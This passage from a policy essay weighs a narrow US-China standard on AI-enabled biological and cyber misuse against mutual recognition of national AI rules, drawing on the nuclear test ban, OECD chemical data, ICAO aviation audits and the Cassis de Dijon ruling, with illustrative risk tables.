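Supporters of a narrow common standard can argue that rivals can fear the same disaster without sharing values. Besides uncontrollable agents, Bessent has suggested discussing the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside any government's control. The official lists come closest to agreeing on these dangers. China's government might worry most that an engineered epidemic would cause unrest, and the American government that it would kill Americans, but both would want to know whether a model could help cause one.

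The United States and the Soviet Union reached a narrow agreement of this kind in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted at least seven, and Moscow offered three.

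Governments can test some foreign AI models without permission. CAISI could examine DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them. A Chinese institute could do the same with open American models, but the strongest American models are closed. The institute could test only the versions of those models that developers sell, if it could buy access at all.

Skeptics reply that the two governments use the same words but have different aims. Trump called fears that AI could wipe out humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Chinese leaders accused Amodei of seeking an advantage for the United States. Both governments have since softened their language, but Bessent still says that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defense is for American developers to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted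 Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers.

Before the September summit, some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was winning the race, according to Asia Times (2026). CAISI's mandate also combines safety testing with assessing foreign competitors, so if it reported that a Chinese model was dangerous, Beijing could reasonably ask whether the finding was motivated by safety or market share.

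The two governments also disagree about who should be in charge. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the dialogue should contribute to global governance with the UN at its center. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The different aims are a serious problem for vague rules but less so for precise ones. If both countries promised to keep AI under "human control", Beijing could say that its content rules kept the promise, and Washington could say the same of a company's ability to switch off its own model. A rule that a model must fail a particular biological test would leave much less room for differing interpretations, whatever each government's reasons for accepting it.

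The lack of inspection is harder to overcome. None of the measures announced so far would let one country examine the other's unreleased models or data centers. A standard for released models could still reduce misuse, because most people who want help with a weapon would have to use a model they can buy or download. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, which can begin before a model is released.

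Biological and cyber misuse are therefore the most realistic subjects for a first common standard between the United States and China. Each government would probably have to test its own developers' closed models, and the other would have to decide whether to believe the results.

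## Whether mutual recognition can replace a single standard

Under mutual recognition, countries accept approval under one another's rules as equivalent to approval under their own. Developer A could get one licence at home and sell its model in the home countries of developers B and C, and no government would have to give up its own rules. Countries without a frontier developer would also have to decide whether to believe foreign test results, since their citizens use foreign models.

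### Recognizing tests, approvals and rules

A government can accept another country's test results, approvals or rules. People often call all three "mutual recognition", but the three leave a government with very different amounts of control.

Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted one another's laboratory data on chemical safety, as long as the laboratory followed the group's test methods and quality rules. A company can test a pesticide on animals once instead of repeating the study for every country, but each government still decides whether the results make the pesticide safe enough to sell. The reusable evidence that the Appia Foundation hopes to produce would work in the same way. OpenAI envisages a network of national institutions that would "recognize trusted evidence", a much smaller commitment than accepting one another's licences.

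The United States and the EU accept some of each other's aviation approvals under an agreement that took effect in 2011. If the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, approves a standard part such as a seat, the American FAA can accept it without examining it again. For a new type of airliner, the second regulator concentrates its own review on new features and on points where the two sets of rules differ, and relies on the first regulator for the rest. This reliance takes trust. After the 737 MAX crashes, EASA examined the redesigned aircraft itself before letting it fly in Europe again.

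The EU's best-known example of accepting another country's rules is the Court of Justice's 1979 judgment in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein*. In 1976 the German importer Rewe wanted to sell Cassis de Dijon, a blackcurrant liqueur containing 15 to 20% alcohol. German officials told Rewe that it could import the liqueur but not sell it, because German law required such drinks to contain at least 32%. The court ruled against Germany. It held that a member country had to admit drinks lawfully produced and sold in another member country, unless its own rule was necessary for a purpose such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision.

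Germany argued that weak liqueurs would lead people to drink more. The judges were not persuaded, partly because Germans often diluted strong drinks anyway. Germany also warned that the least demanding country's rules would end up applying in all the others, so that a single country "could enact legislation for the whole Community".

That did not happen to dangerous products, because governments could still restrict them on public health grounds. From 1985 they also agreed on common safety requirements for goods such as toys and machinery. Mutual recognition was easiest for products like liqueur, where a mistake would do little harm.

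Suppose C's model answers 4% of restricted biology questions. C's country allows up to 5%, and A's allows up to 2%. What happens when C tries to sell the model in A's country depends on what A's government recognizes:

| A's government recognizes | Similar to | Result for C's model |
|---|---|---|
| C's country's test results | OECD chemical data | A's government accepts the 4% figure without a new test and refuses the model |
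| C's country's approvals | US-EU aviation certificates | The model enters if it has a licence and A's government has agreed that C's regulator works to an adequate standard |
| C's country's rules | Cassis de Dijon | The model enters because it is legal in C's country, unless A's government can justify an exception |

In the last case, the model may not have been examined by anyone, because if C's country had no rules for frontier AI, every model there would be legal.

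### How civil aviation combines the two

Civil aviation uses a common minimum standard and mutual recognition together. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention (text in FCDO 1953), created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, to write standards for matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. ICAO's governing council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's members object.

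A country that can't or won't follow an ICAO standard may stay in the organization, but it must immediately tell ICAO how its practice differs, and ICAO must tell every other member. If the council amends a standard and a country doesn't change its rules to match, the country has 60 days to give notice.

Every ICAO member must accept another member's certificates for aircraft and crews if the requirements behind them were at least as strict as ICAO's. A country with stricter rules can't turn away a foreign airliner just because it doesn't meet those rules. But if an aircraft fell short of an international standard when its own country certified it, its certificate must come with a list of the ways it fell short. The aircraft then needs permission from each country it enters.

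A government can depart from the minimum aviation standard, but its airlines may lose the right to have their certificates accepted abroad. An AI treaty could work similarly. C's government could keep a looser rule on protecting model weights if it declared the difference, and A's government could then refuse C's models.

### What the audits have found

Such declarations help only if they are accurate. ICAO began auditing its members in 1999, after a rise in accidents. The auditors examine national regulators, not airlines. They use up to 790 standard questions on matters such as aviation law, inspectors' qualifications and whether the regulator gets safety problems fixed. A country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

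ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67% for 159 countries in 2024, up from 62.47% in 2014. ICAO reported an average of 69% for 2025. A paper by ICAO (2025) puts the 2024 average about a point lower. According to the same paper, 133 of the 187 audited countries scored at least 60%, and six countries, including Russia, had nine unresolved "significant safety concerns" between them.

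Countries do better at writing aviation safety rules than at enforcing them. In 2024, the average was 78% for legislation and 57% for resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, the figures were 83% and 36%. A government that recognized a foreign regulator after reading only its laws could badly overestimate how well it enforces them.

About a third of ICAO's members also have trouble establishing procedures to update their laws or regulations in time when standards change. ICAO says that 188 countries had used its electronic system to declare differences from its standards by 2024, but only a little over 60% of audited countries had an effective system for identifying and reporting them.

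A regulator can also change a lot between audits. Over ten years, scores rose by an average of about 21 points in 50 repeat audits and fell by an average of about 15 in 39. ICAO completed 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At that pace it would take about 16 years to audit every member once, though it chooses countries according to risk and makes shorter checks in between. It also postponed ten activities over those three years at governments' request.

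A modest audit score doesn't mean that flying is dangerous. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reports that the country scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit and that the auditors found no significant safety issues. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, even a significant safety concern shows weak government oversight, not necessarily an unsafe airline. Airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, though these killed 387 people, more than in 2024.

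ICAO says the audits, better technology and other safety measures all contributed to the long fall in fatal accidents, but its figures don't show how much each one helped. A country with a weak regulator also benefits from the work of stronger ones, because most large airliners come from manufacturers that American and European regulators certify. But an AI regulator in a country with its own frontier developer would have no stronger regulator to rely on in this way.

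### Five developers and one lax regime

A numerical example shows when different national rules are safer than a weak common one. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. The chance of at least one disaster that year is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The table shows how this changes when developers work under looser rules. The percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

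| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster if failures are independent | Chance if failures overlap completely | Average number of developers that fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 1% | 4.9% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% under a lax regime | 13.5% | 10% | 0.14 |
| All five at 3% under a compromise standard | 14.1% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Two at 1%, three at 10% after two careful developers move | 28.6% | 10% | 0.32 |

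If failures are independent, one lax regime nearly triples the total danger, even though the other four developers are as careful as before. A compromise standard at 3% makes the riskiest developer much safer but slightly raises the total danger, because the other four become less careful. The compromise would improve on the separate rules only if it brought every developer below about 2.9%. This is a good argument for recognition, since a weak common standard can be worse than a mixture of strict and lax ones.

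But the argument depends on the careful developers staying where they are. If one moved to the lax country, the danger would rise to 21.4%, and if two moved, it would be twice as high as under the compromise. Recognition gives them a reason to move, because a licence from the lax country would let them sell in every other market. Without recognition, a developer that moved would still have to pass the test in A's country to sell there.

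Failures may also be connected. Several developers could use the same faulty monitoring software, or one group of attackers could try every model. At the extreme, any year bad enough to make a careful developer fail would make the others fail too, so the chance of at least one disaster would equal the riskiest developer's chance. The compromise standard would then look far better than separate rules, with a 3% chance of a disaster against 10%. The two careful developers' move to the compromise standard would not raise that chance, but more developers would fail in a bad year. The average number of failures is the same whether or not they are connected.

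A common standard can make developers more likely to fail together. If all five developers relied on the same biological test and it missed a dangerous ability, all five might be at 10% while their governments believed they were at 3%. Different national tests would make that less likely, because one country's testers might notice what another's had missed.

### What recognition needs

Recognition is safest when countries' rules are similarly strict. If the lax regime in the example held its developer to 2% instead of 10%, the total danger would be 5.9%, not much more than when all five were at 1%. Frontier AI rules don't meet this condition, because the EU, California and China require very different things of developers. Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly risk under any of these regimes, so governments can't tell how similar the risks are. They could instead compare specific requirements,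 such as whether outsiders must test a model before release.

Countries also need to inspect one another's regulators. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the agreement was not fully working for human medicines until 2019. Before that, American and European officials spent about five years assessing how the other side inspected factories. Both sides had experienced regulators and broadly similar rules, so newer AI regulators might take longer.

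The network of AI safety institutes has compared test methods, but nobody checks whether a member's government would act on a bad result. An auditor could start from ICAO's questions and ask whether a country has a law requiring frontier developers to meet safety standards, enough qualified staff, and a record of making developers fix problems. The United States would fail on the first point because it has no such federal law.

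An audit of this kind could be done without seeing developers' secrets, which is partly why Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies. Sharing the findings may be harder. Aviation bodies tried to set up a common system for sharing audit information but gave it up after raising legal and technical problems, and each continued to cooperate with ICAO separately.

A government must also be able to withdraw recognition. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its regulator fell short of ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. A partial penalty like this is easier to use than a complete ban. Under a similar penalty for AI, C could keep selling its current model in A's country but not its next one.

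Withdrawing recognition protects a country much less from AI than from unsafe aircraft. If A's government bars an unsafe airline, its planes can't crash on A's cities, but barring C's model wouldn't keep out an epidemic that the model helped start abroad. In the example, refusing to recognize the lax regime would leave the yearly danger at 13.5% unless the loss of customers led the lax government to change its rules.

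Finally, developers must not be able to relocate easily. The Chicago Convention partly deals with this problem for pilots. A country may refuse to recognize, for flights over its own territory, licences that other countries have given to its citizens, so it can stop a pilot who failed its test from flying there after passing an easier one abroad. A's government could likewise refuse to recognize a foreign licence held by a company with its headquarters or most of its researchers in A's country.

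Moving a whole frontier developer abroad would be difficult, because it would have to bring its researchers and find enough chips and electricity. Moving a training run is easier. American companies are already building large data centres abroad, and OpenAI announced one in the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Conditions on chip exports could apply to the new site, but they would have less effect on researchers who left to start a company in a country with lax rules, particularly if that country could get chips elsewhere.

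### A common minimum with recognition above it

Governments could agree on a minimum for catastrophic risks and recognize one another's rules on everything else, as the EU did with dangerous products and other goods. Suppose the minimum brought the lax regime in the example from 10% down to 3%, while the other four developers stayed at 1%. If failures were independent, the yearly danger would fall from 13.5% to 6.8%. The minimum would help even more if developers moved:

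| Developers' response | Danger with a lax regime at 10% | Danger with a common minimum at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Two careful developers move | 28.6% | 10.5% |
| All four careful developers move | 41.0% | 14.1% |

The common minimum and the compromise standard have the same worst result. Unless the compromise forbade developers to be safer than 3%, it would also be a minimum, and both plans would depend on whether careful developers stayed careful.

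The combination could also give developers of open models a reason to take part. Caputo and colleagues recommended that Britain offer them free tests and safety certificates. A certificate would be worth more if other countries accepted it, and customers abroad might choose a certified model over an unchecked one. The certificate should cover only the tested version, since users could remove the safeguards after downloading the model.

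Mutual recognition would still require governments to write a minimum standard. The United States and China would have to agree on the test, the limit, and how to change them, so recognition would leave them less to negotiate but would not remove the most disputed issues. They would also have to agree on which risks the minimum covers. If it covered biological weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control, a country with no rules on loss of control could still license a dangerous model, and the others would have to accept it.

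The minimum could also lead strict countries to weaken their rules. If A's government had to accept every foreign model that met the 3% minimum, A would complain that it alone had to meet 1%, and its government might then relax its rule. The Cassis de Dijon ruling reduces this danger by letting a country keep a stricter rule when public health requires it. But in Europe a court decides whether an exception is necessary. Without a court that both Washington and Beijing accepted, either government could call almost any trade barrier a safety measure.

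Updating the minimum would be difficult too. Under the Chicago Convention, new airworthiness standards don't apply to aircraft types whose prototypes go to regulators within three years of the standard's adoption. That gives manufacturers time to finish a design, but a similar exemption for AI could let several generations of models follow the old rule. Developers also keep training and updating models after release, so a licence that was sound in March might not cover the model's abilities in June. Countries would need to agree on which updates require a new test, or A's government could end up recognizing a licence for a model that C no longer sells.
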